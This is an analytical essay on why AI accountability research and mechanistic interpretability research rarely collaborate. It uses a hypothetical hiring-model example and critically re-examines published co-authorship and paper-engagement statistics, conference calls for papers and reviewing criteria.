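# Why AI accountability research and research on model internals have stayed separate

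## What accountability research and model-internals research are

Accountability research and model-internals research are two branches of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Accountability researchers document the harms AI systems cause, audit the systems, and work out who must answer for the harm. Model-internals researchers examine the numbers a trained system computes with to explain why it behaves as it does. Both groups want AI systems that outsiders can inspect, yet they seldom write papers together. One group of explanations for this is institutional and concerns where researchers publish, what they studied, and who pays them.

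Most accountability research belongs to a wider community, AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared papers from that community's two largest conferences with papers on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing harm. Concerns found mostly in the ethics papers included automated decisions that can't be appealed, management by algorithm at work, and the collection of data without consent. The characteristic tool of accountability research is the audit, a structured check of an AI system against a stated question or standard, such as a statute, a statistical test or a company's own promise. An auditor may never examine the software, since contracts, complaint files and interviews can show who bought a system and who knew of its faults.

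Internals research studies how AI models compute their outputs. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes for a particular input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test the hypothesis. The paper defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

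Mechanistic interpretability is the best-known form of this work, but Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that "mechanistic" is used in four ways. The strictest meaning covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network. A looser one covers any research that describes a model's weights or activations, which is roughly what "model-internals research" means. The other two are social, with the word referring either to the work of one particular community or to interpretability research of any kind.

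### One hiring model, two investigations

Suppose a retailer receives 4,000 applications for 40 warehouse jobs. It buys a screening service that runs on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The service feeds each applicant's CV and the job advertisement into the model, which returns a score from 1 to 10. A recruiter reads only the 200 highest-scoring applications.

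An accountability researcher would begin with the 3,800 people whose applications no human read. The researcher would ask whether older applicants, or women, get through less often than others with the same qualifications. Other questions are whether anyone told the applicants that software had ranked them, whether they can contest the result, and whether the retailer, the vendor or the company that trained the model is responsible if the ranking was unfair. The researcher might submit the same CV twice with only the name changed, and compare pass rates in the real pool. If 6 in 100 men reach the recruiter and 4 in 100 women do, women pass at two thirds of the men's rate, and the researcher would then check whether anything relevant to warehouse work explains the difference. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

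The accountability researcher's work ends with an audit report. It would contain the pass rates, the test CVs, an account of who made which choice, and probably a remedy, such as fixing the tool, dropping it or reconsidering the rejected applicants. A regulator, a court or a rejected applicant could use the report.

An internals researcher would more likely start with a single score and ask which computations produced it. Deleting the applicant's name may not do much to hide their sex, because a women's football club or a long gap in employment can also indicate it. So the researcher records the model's activations on several thousand CVs and trains a probe, a small model that predicts the applicant's sex from them. If the activations at one layer form a list of numbers **a**, the simplest probe learns a second list **w** of the same length, multiplies matching entries and adds up the products.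 A high total predicts "woman" and a low total predicts "man". A probe that works shows that the activations contain this information, but not that it affects the score. To test that, the researcher removes the direction **w** from the activations, runs the CVs again and checks whether the scores change.

The internals researcher describes a mechanism, including which layer holds the information and how far the scores shift without it. The researcher also provides the code and perhaps an edit that an engineer could apply. The finding is about the model, so it may matter to every employer that uses the same one. But it doesn't cover what this retailer knew or what it owes to anyone. The two researchers would also judge each other's results by different tests.

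### What an outsider gets to see

Access determines how much of either investigation is possible. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual vocabulary for describing access. Legal scholars and interpretability researchers wrote it together, which is unusual, and published it at an accountability conference.

| Access | What the outsider gets | A use on the hiring model |
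|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Submit paired CVs and compare the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | See how close a CV that scored 4 came to scoring 5 |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to retrain the model | Train the probe, remove the direction, rerun the CVs |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, code, deployment details, internal test results | Check whose past hiring decisions went into the training data |

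Gradients, in the third row, measure how much an output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly.

The last two rows do not overlap. In Casper and colleagues' tally of auditing techniques, white-box access enables none of the techniques that depend on outside-the-box access, and vice versa. A vendor could hand over every weight and still leave accountability researchers without the document they need. If the vendor built its service on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, internals researchers can start immediately, but only on the original model, not the vendor's adapted version.

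Researchers disagree somewhat about how much an auditor can learn from outside a system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model and the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that the results of such an audit show how the system would really behave. Casper and colleagues answer that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased.

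### Two origins

Fairness and accountability research got its own workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on 12 December 2014, when Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. The workshop's description lists employment among the decisions at stake and quotes a White House report's warning about an "opaque decision-making environment". Two of the questions on the agenda look prescient: how to test existing classifiers in practice for compliance with a policy, which is auditing, and how to design classifiers that people could easily interpret.

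Barocas later chaired a full conference that grew out of the workshop. According to ACM FAccT, it first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, with 17 peer-reviewed papers and an audience from law and the social sciences as well as computer science. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, in 2019. It changed its name from FAT* to FAccT immediately after the 2020 meeting.

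The other origin is in computer vision. On 10 March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and four colleagues at OpenAI published *Zoom In* in the online journal *Distill*. The essay proposed that a network's basic units are features, which are directions in the space of a layer's activations. It also proposed that weights connect features into circuits, which are small sub-networks that carry out a recognisable computation. The test case was InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. One of those neurons responded to cars, and the weights leading into it showed that it combined wheel features at the bottom of its input region with car-window features at the top.

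Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to separate this work from saliency maps, which only highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. In 2021 the circuits researchers, by then at the AI company Anthropic, turned to language models. Researchers in natural language processing had already been publishing analyses of networks' internals since at least 2016, and had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the two groups as parallel communities with similar methods and little contact, so internals research should not be treated as a single bloc.

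### Why people expected the two to meet

Both fields objected to opacity. Olah and colleagues challenged the picture of the network as a black box. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, later argued for internals research in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and one of his examples would have suited the 2014 workshop. He points out that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use a model that nobody can explain.

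The shared word covers different problems, however. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) defines opacity as a person's lack of knowledge about the elements of a system that matter for their purposes. By that definition, the hiring model is opaque to a rejected applicant in one way and to an engineer in another. The applicant may want a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the application would have produced a different result. Methods for generating these exist, and Kästner and Crook think they are valuable, but such an explanation reveals very little about how the model works as a whole or what it will do with an unfamiliar kind of CV, which the engineer may need to know.

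The most explicit calls to bring the two fields together came in 2023 under the label "sociotechnical", which means treating a technology together with the people and institutions around it. In July, Lazar and Nelson (2023) argued in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short piece in *Science*, that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Three months later, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to apply such an approach, with three layers of evaluation, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. For the hiring model, the capability layer would cover whether scores change with the applicant's name, the human interaction layer would cover whether recruiters defer to the scores, and the systemic impact layer would cover what happens to a labour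 market in which many employers use the same model.

That November a workshop at Stanford brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, record an argument by Dylan Hadfield-Menell that shows how the two groups might agree. If a machine maximises a score that counts only some of the independent things a person cares about, then under mild assumptions it ends up sacrificing the uncounted things without limit. Similarly, if the score omits some people's interests, those people end up actively worse off. A standard safety argument thus becomes an argument for including more people. Some in the audience doubted that real systems meet the assumption of independence. The argument rests on a theorem about objectives and doesn't require examining a network's internals.

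Sociotechnical proposals generally do little to connect these two kinds of research, because they mostly ask safety researchers to take account of society, which an evaluator can do without examining a model's activations. The recent *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly draws lessons from past disasters and recommends that companies create senior safety roles, make processes traceable and reward habitual critics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their comparison because "it remains unclear what the term denotes in practice" and how it differs from other safety work, which seems a fair reason.

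### Structural causes, and a problem with the counts

A cause of separation is structural if it would keep researchers apart even if they agreed. Suppose the two researchers in the hiring case agree that the model mistreats older applicants and that finding the mechanism would help. They may still have no journal whose referees can judge both halves of their paper, or no way to get the weights from the vendor. A disagreement over whether present discrimination matters more than future catastrophe is not structural, because one side could in principle persuade the other.

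Five structural causes come up repeatedly: the two groups publish in different venues, train in different disciplines, depend on different funders, accept different kinds of evidence, and have different access to models' weights. Standards of evidence fit this list less neatly because they are partly beliefs, and become structural only when referees and regulators enforce them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding, institutional silos and disciplinary make-up as questions that their analysis of papers could not settle.

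The separation is also hard to measure because the available counts mostly compare AI ethics with AI safety, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do, and as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) does. These fields correspond only loosely to accountability research and internals research. AI safety includes much work on robustness and on learning by trial and error that doesn't involve studying a network's internals. AI ethics includes moral philosophy and studies of AI's environmental impact. Researchers also disagree about the border between safety and ethics. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs within safety.

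There is some support for using ethics and safety papers as a stand-in for accountability and internals research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found circuit analysis, along with most other mechanistic methods, only among their safety papers. But they assembled that collection partly from the output of 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, so the result depends partly on where they looked. They also found ethics papers that use autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct data, to study bias in a model's internal representations. And a linguist's paper on how a language model stores grammar is internals research that may appear in neither collection. A count of ethics and safety papers can therefore miss contact between accountability and internals researchers, or suggest a gap that is due more to the rest of AI safety than to internals researchers.

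## Counts of papers and co-authors in the two literatures

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller released in December 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026, is the main source of evidence on co-authorship. Its figures cover the broader fields of AI ethics and AI safety, not accountability research and research on model internals specifically.

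Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy systems. They kept every paper that matched any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about other topics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. The number of papers per year rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024. The 2025 figure is lower, but it leaves out two of the largest conferences.

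Each paper's label also depends on its keyword matches. A paper's score is its number of safety matches divided by its total number of matches, so a paper with only safety keywords scores 1 ("pure safety"), one with only ethics keywords scores 0 ("pure ethics"), and anything in between is "mixed". Of the papers, 44.6% are pure safety, 45.9% are pure ethics and 9.5% are mixed. Authors get a score in the same way, from all their papers together.

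Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together. They excluded everyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 authors. The network's homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group, was 83.1%.

### Homophily worked by hand

Let SS be the number of links between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number that cross. Then

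homophily = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE).

A hypothetical example with six authors and four papers shows how co-author links are counted. Ana, Ben and Carla write a safety paper together, which makes three links. Carla and Dev write another safety paper, which adds one. Dev, Eva and Femi write an ethics paper, which adds three more. Dev and Eva write a second ethics paper, but they are already linked, so the total stays at seven. Five of the six authors have worked on one side only. Dev has one safety paper and two ethics papers, so there is one link between the two sides if Dev is classified as an ethics author and two if Dev is classified as a safety author.

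| Treatment of Dev | Links within a group | Links counted | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev joins ethics, where most of Dev's papers are | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| "Mixed" becomes a third group | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Dev's links don't count | 4 | 4 | 100% |

Homophily can also be calculated for each field separately. With Dev in ethics, four links involve a safety author and three of those stay within safety, so safety's homophily is 75%. Roytburg and Miller report 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. Both are lower than the overall 83.1% because a link between the fields counts against each field separately but only once in the overall figure.

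### The half of the authors who are mixed

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328, or 51%, are mixed. Pure authors have only papers of their own type, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written one together. If only pure authors counted, homophily would be exactly 100%. The reported figure of 83.1% must therefore include mixed authors, although Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

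The paper doesn't state how Roytburg and Miller treated the mixed authors, but they evidently put each one on one side or the other, as in the first row of the table. In all ten sets of results they report, the overall figure and the figures for the two fields fit the two-group formula above, to within rounding. These figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join safety to safety, 36 join ethics to ethics and 17 cross between the fields. The proceedings version links to the code and data, so anyone can check which rule they used.

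The 51% and 83% figures are compatible because an author with nine safety papers and one ethics paper is labelled mixed but would most naturally be placed on the safety side when counting links. Authors also become more likely to be labelled mixed with each paper they write. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. If people with two papers had drawn both at random from the whole collection, 59% of them would be mixed. The actual figure for authors with two or more papers is lower, so authors do tend to stay on one side, but the two groups are far from closed. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that a binary is a poor model of the debate about AI, and the 51% figure gives that argument some support.

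Random links in a network with these proportions would produce homophily of about 51%, compared with the observed 83.1%, so authors co-author across the two literatures roughly a third as often as they would by chance. Roytburg and Miller tested the result against two kinds of randomised network and found that chance alone is very unlikely to explain it.

In their tests, each author's label comes from the author's papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so their labels can tend to match even if they have no preference for working with people like themselves. Suppose two people have three papers each, one of them joint, and a coin toss decides the topic of each paper. If each person's label follows the majority of their papers, the two will get the same label 62.5% of the time, rather than 50%. The comparison with shuffled labels can't correct for this, because shuffling breaks the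 connection between co-authors' labels and their shared papers. Some of the 83.1% is therefore an effect of the method, though probably not most of it. A cleaner study would label each author by papers other than the one that created the link.

### Keywords that carry part of the answer

Any comparison of accountability and internals research using these figures depends heavily on the keyword lists. Roytburg and Miller's safety list includes "interpretability", "explainability", "mechanistic interpretability" and "AI transparency". Their ethics list includes "transparency", "algorithmic accountability" and "algorithmic audit". The instructions for Gemini likewise put interpretability under safety, and transparency and accountability under ethics.

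Part of the split therefore comes from how papers are labeled, before any links are counted. A paper on a network's internals is labeled safety if it uses no ethics keyword, regardless of its authors' views on safety. About a third of the papers (2,156 of 6,442) come from computational linguistics conferences, where some interpretability researchers may never have considered themselves safety researchers. A paper that helps rejected loan applicants understand a decision would also be labeled safety if it contained "explainability" and no ethics keyword.

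A study that looked for gender bias in the hiring model's activations would probably match both "interpretability" and "gender bias" and be counted as mixed. The 609 mixed papers are the place to look for overlap between accountability and internals research, but the network analysis assigns their authors to one side or the other.

The keywords are also rather imprecise. Roytburg and Miller tested them on 225 papers they had sorted by hand. The safety list caught 90.7% of the safety papers and the ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers, but the false-positive rates were 41.3% and 56%, so they added Gemini as a second filter. They checked 120 of its decisions by hand and agreed with nearly all. But they used Gemini only to select papers for the collection. The scores still came from keyword counts, so a stray "validation" (a safety keyword) or "copyright" (an ethics keyword) could make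 a paper count as mixed.

Safety papers may also be becoming a worse stand-in for research on model internals. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a more recent count, found that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while the combined share of robustness, defences, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60%. The paper warns that shares are unstable for years with fewer than 50 papers, so the 2020 figures may be uncertain. But if the trend is right, most of the recent safety papers in any such count are about something other than model internals.

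### What happens without the best-connected authors

Roytburg and Miller next removed the authors with the most links and measured homophily again. It rose to 85.8% after 100 removals, 89.7% after 200 and 90.7% after 400. By then only about 9 links in 100 crossed between the fields, down from 17. The best-connected authors' links evidently cross between the fields more often than other links do. This isn't very surprising, since people with many co-authors usually have many papers and so more chances to write on both subjects.

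The paper goes further and argues that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. To test this, Roytburg and Miller looked at shortest paths. If Ana has written with Carla, Carla with Dev, and Dev with Eva, the shortest path from Ana to Eva has three steps, or "hops", and goes through Carla and Dev. In the real network, the top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. The top 5% lie on 88.1%. (The abstract attributes the second finding to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

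The comparison networks suggest that these figures mostly reflect how co-authorship is organised, rather than a fragile bridge between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller kept every link in place and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the paths, and the top 5% carried 86.4%. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% are therefore related to the divide. When they instead kept each author's number of links but rewired who was linked to whom, the top 1% carried 38.3%. The remaining difference arises because a few busy people hold many groups together, as one would expect even in a field with no internal divide.

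The paper also reports that after 100 of the best-connected authors are removed, the share of paths that run through the top 1% falls to 0.0%. This drop is nearly automatic, because the top 1% is only about 46 people and the removals evidently include all of them. The share also falls to 0.0% in both randomised networks.

Distance between authors is somewhat better evidence of separation, though the gap is small. Within five hops, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when field labels are assigned at random. The figure is 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author is slightly harder to reach from within ethics than from safety. The average for pairs within one field is 19.3%, also below the random figure, so the boundary between the fields can't explain the whole shortfall. At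 seven hops, the gap between cross-field pairs and the within-field average shrinks to one percentage point and is no longer statistically significant.

A second network, which links papers that share an author, shows more contact. Its homophily is 71.2%, and more than half of the links that involve a safety paper connect it to an ethics paper. Many people who write about safety also write about ethics, at least as the keywords define them, but they are less likely to write with a co-author from the other side.

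### Whether papers discuss the other field

Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read or answer each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the papers themselves, 3,555 in all. Their 1,775 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, so they don't include ethics papers from general machine-learning conferences. Their 1,780 safety papers include preprints from laboratories' websites. Roytburg and Miller left these preprints out and so missed much of the informal safety literature.

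Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. Integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

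| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

One example of coexistence is a project that used public deliberation to decide how a language model should behave, but said little about the main concerns of AI safety. A confrontational ethics paper called worries about losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns". One bridging paper argues that the communities in which a model is deployed should supply its values. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are more likely to bridge or coexist. All three differences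 are statistically significant.

In the study, 95.4% of the papers are classed as disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as "a deliberate refusal to engage", but a low score on both scales doesn't show what anyone intended. There may be no reason to discuss AI safety in a paper on a faster fairness test, for example. The study also doesn't compare these fields with another neighbouring pair, so it is hard to know whether 95.4% is unusual.

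More importantly for accountability and internals, the model was instructed not to count using the other field's methods as engagement, or showing how a technical property leads to a harm such as discrimination as, by itself, integration. An internals study that traced unfair scores in the hiring model to a particular layer could therefore count as disengaged. The 95.4% figure shows how rarely papers discuss the relationship between ethics and safety, but it is a much weaker measure of how often researchers borrow each other's tools. Still, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers don't even mention the other field or its literature.

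The labels are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, including all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes and 100 that it had labeled disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations for the scores they disagreed with and changed their own scores when convinced, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The first pair of numbers better indicates how reliably two independent readers would apply the scales.

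Errors among the disengaged papers could matter most because that group is so large. If the model misclassified just one in a hundred of them, about 34 papers would belong in another group, which is more than half the number now in the bridging group.

### Shared methods, and what bridging papers are about

In a separate analysis, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers by the risks they address and the methods they propose. The two fields look closer in this analysis because both use saliency maps, counterfactual explanations, gradient-based methods, and autoencoders, which safety researchers use to find concepts that people can interpret. The main exceptions are circuit analysis and causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about a circuit by swapping activations that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. Both methods come from safety research, and ethics researchers have not yet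 widely adopted them.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's taxonomy of ethics methods includes "applied mechanistic interpretability", a category they assigned 78 times. Their example is a FAccT paper on social bias in image models. They labelled every paper using the categories of both fields, so some of the 78 may be safety papers. One author did the labelling from titles and abstracts, and nobody checked it independently. It is reasonable to conclude that some work on model internals reaches ethics venues, but the labels are too uncertain to show precisely how much.

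Papers that engage with the other field tend to be about values, such as whose preferences a system should follow, and are less often about the engineering of models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared many categories, which makes some differences likely to look striking by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. Only some of the differences remained statistically significant after the correction.

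| Category | Disengaged papers | Papers in the rare modes | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative and moral reasoning | 9.9% | 30.5% of bridging papers | Yes |
| Learning human preferences as a reward | 10.1% | 37.5% of confrontational papers | Yes |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 20.2% | None of the 59 bridging papers | Yes |
| Risks from noisy data and outliers | 12.3% | None of the 59 bridging papers | No |
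| Methods for transparency, explainability and interpretability | 18.6% | 3.4% to 9.7%, depending on the mode | No |
| Methods for fairness and inclusive design | 29.7% | 18.1% to 25.0%, depending on the mode | No |

The transparency row is the closest to internals research. The lowest figure, 3.4%, represents two of the 59 bridging papers. If the rate were the same as among disengaged papers, there would be about eleven. The gap is large and fits the general pattern, but it could still be due to chance.

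Papers in the rare modes raise opaque or inaccessible automated decisions as a risk more often than disengaged papers do (36.1% to 40.6%, against 26.9%), though this difference is not significant after correction either. They seldom offer a method for making the decisions less opaque. In this they resemble the sociotechnical proposals of 2023, which also brought the fields together mostly without examining a network's internals.

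Public oversight, including independent audits and incident reporting, came up in 13 of the 38 bridging papers from safety but in only 1 of the 21 from ethics. These numbers are small, and ethics papers discuss audits at length elsewhere. Still, accountability seems to be a more common topic when safety researchers engage with ethics than when ethics researchers engage with safety.

### Distance and cause

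The two studies give good evidence that ethics and safety researchers write together less than chance would predict and seldom discuss each other's positions. The evidence that the co-authorship links between the two groups could disappear if a few researchers left is weak. Neither study directly measured how far apart accountability research and research on model internals are.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the barriers are "more social and institutional than they are intellectual", and that separate conferences, funding streams and academic departments sustain the divide. They may be right, but their network contains only authors, papers and keywords, not who paid for the work or which department it came from. They reason that the fields share many themes and still don't collaborate, so institutions must be keeping them apart. But people can share a theme and disagree about it. The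 same 17 crossing links in 100 could appear because referees reject joint papers, because funders support only one half of a project, or because few researchers want to write such papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that private funding, lobbying and geopolitical interests may be the main causes of confrontation between the fields, but they leave that question to fieldwork.

Counts could provide better evidence about causes if they compared cases that differ in only one respect. If departments matter, for example, safety and ethics researchers at the same university should write together more often when they also share a department. If conferences matter, joint papers should become more common after a conference starts inviting them. Neither study makes such a comparison. Roytburg and Miller also pool all six years into one network, so their results can't show whether the fields are moving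 apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of the two sets of papers has become more similar over time, mostly because the wording of safety papers has moved towards that of ethics papers. They add that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more alike.

The two narrower fields would be fairly easy to count directly, since both teams have released their data. One could list everyone who has written papers on circuits, probes and activations, list everyone who has written papers on audits and liability, and count the names that appear on both.

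## Where the work is published and how venues sort it

Roytburg and Miller named separate conferences as one of the institutions that keep ethics and safety researchers apart. Organisers publish calls for papers, instructions for reviewers and sometimes accounts of how they chose the programme, all of which are good evidence on this point. These documents cover accountability research and internals research fairly directly, so there is less need to use ethics and safety as stand-ins.

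### What the organisers ask for

FAccT and AIES, the two conferences that supplied Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics papers, are also the natural venues for accountability research. Both are open to work on model internals. FAccT lists interpretability as a topic for its June 2027 meeting, alongside audits, liability and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety". AIES's call for papers for last October's meeting in Malmö, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), also included interpretability, as well as "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.

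FAccT's organisers treat a paper as out of scope if it lacks "deep engagement with the social components of computational systems" or if its concerns are purely hypothetical. A paper that only explains a circuit would fail the first test. AIES's organisers instead encourage work on real deployments and encourage authors to tie ethical claims to particular legal, organisational or policy settings.

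Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have mostly met at workshops alongside large machine-learning conferences. They held one at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, another at NeurIPS in 2025 and a third at ICML in Seoul this July. The 2025 workshop drew over 600 people, according to *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the third.

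The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that would "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". In 2024 the organisers welcomed software, datasets, tutorials, negative results and position pieces, and told authors that reviewers would judge originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. Those topics included applications to real-world problems, but the examples were jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and hallucinations. The call had no rule about social engagement like FAccT's.

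| | FAccT 2027 | AIES 2026 | Mechanistic interpretability workshops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper deadline | 3 November 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 8 May 2026 (ICML) |
| Wait for a final decision | 20 weeks, including a round of revision | 8 weeks | 5 weeks (ICML 2026) |
| Maximum length, without references | 14 pages in one column | 10 pages in two columns | 4 or 9 pages (NeurIPS 2025) |
| Formal publication | Full paper or abstract only | Full paper or abstract only | None |
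| Reviewers | Drawn from six focus areas, including law and philosophy | Chosen under co-chairs from computing, law, social science and philosophy | People who have written a mechanistic interpretability paper (sought in 2025) |

Computer scientists count a paper in conference proceedings as equal to a journal article, but some journals in other fields won't consider work that has already appeared in proceedings. FAccT and AIES therefore let authors present a paper but publish only its abstract, so they can still submit the full text to a law review.

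A lawyer writing alone can publish only the abstract at FAccT and keep the full paper for a law review. A lawyer and a computer scientist who write together have to make one choice for the whole paper, and they can't change it after submission. Publishing the full paper in the proceedings may prevent the lawyer from publishing it in a law review, while publishing only the abstract leaves the computer scientist without a full paper in the proceedings. FAccT's organisers report that most authors have chosen full publication.

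The interpretability workshops are non-archival, meaning they don't publish proceedings, so a paper presented there can still go to a conference or journal. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited work "at any stage", including papers that ICML's main conference had already accepted. The non-archival format suits a field in which people want quick reactions to new results, but it is less useful to someone whose department counts only formal publications.

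### How FAccT assigns its reviewers

FAccT 2026 received 985 full papers, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. Authors choose a focus area when they submit. The programme chairs use it, along with reviewers' bids and publication records, to assign three reviewers and an area chair to each paper.

| Primary focus area | Accepted papers, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
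| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

None of the six areas corresponds to work on weights and activations, so these figures don't measure how much internals research FAccT accepts. An internals study would probably go under evaluations or system development, which together make up 45% of the programme. Both areas are broad. Evaluations, for example, covers audits, new metrics and studies of environmental impact, so a reviewer who chose it might never have trained a probe.

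AIES also recruits reviewers from a broad range of fields. It advertised for them in *AIES 2026 invites PC members!*, a post on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. The interpretability workshops recruit more narrowly. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) asked for reviewers who had written a mechanistic interpretability paper. This is a sensible way to find people who can spot a faulty experiment, but it excludes nearly everyone who could judge whether the experiment matters to an employment tribunal.

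### One paper, two sets of reviewers

Suppose a team studies the hiring model's internals. A probe predicts each applicant's sex from the activations at one layer with 92% accuracy. The team then removes the direction that the probe uses and ranks the applicants again. The pass rate for men falls from 6 to 5.5 in 100 and the rate for women rises from 4 to 4.5, which halves the gap.

Neither deadlines nor double-submission rules would have stopped the team from submitting this paper to an accountability venue. They could have sent it to the ICML workshop on 8 May and to AIES on 21 May, because AIES bars only papers that an archival venue has already published or accepted. If AIES had rejected it in July, they could still have submitted it to FAccT by the November deadline.

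Judging by the workshop's written criteria, reviewers would first consider novelty, and the team's work would look somewhat weak because probes and removing a direction are both old techniques. The reviewers would then want a fair comparison with simpler remedies. The 2024 organisers asked where mechanistic interpretability beats baselines such as fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. If fine-tuning on balanced data closes the whole gap, the edit looks much less interesting.

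They would also ask about side effects, such as whether the edited model still prefers applicants who can drive a forklift, because the same organisers noted that edits to a model often have unintended effects. A careful reviewer would request a control in which the team removes a random direction and checks that the gap doesn't change. The reviewer would also ask what causes the half of the gap that remains after the original edit.

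FAccT's reviewers would raise different concerns. The FAccT (2026) reviewer guide tells them to flag privacy problems and unethically collected data, so they would ask where the several thousand CVs came from and whether the applicants had consented to this use. They would probably ask how the team knew each applicant's sex, since guessing it from first names would carry one classifier's errors into another. Others would ask whether any recruiter reads only the top 200, who would be responsible for applying the edit, and whether a gap of one percentage point is lawful.

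FAccT would be the easier audience on one point. In its guide, it tells reviewers not to criticise a method for being too simple or penalise authors for using an older model. The lack of novelty that could get the paper rejected at the workshop therefore shouldn't count against it at FAccT. The paper could also use a small open-weight model, which is often what internals researchers can get, as long as its argument didn't depend on having the newest one.

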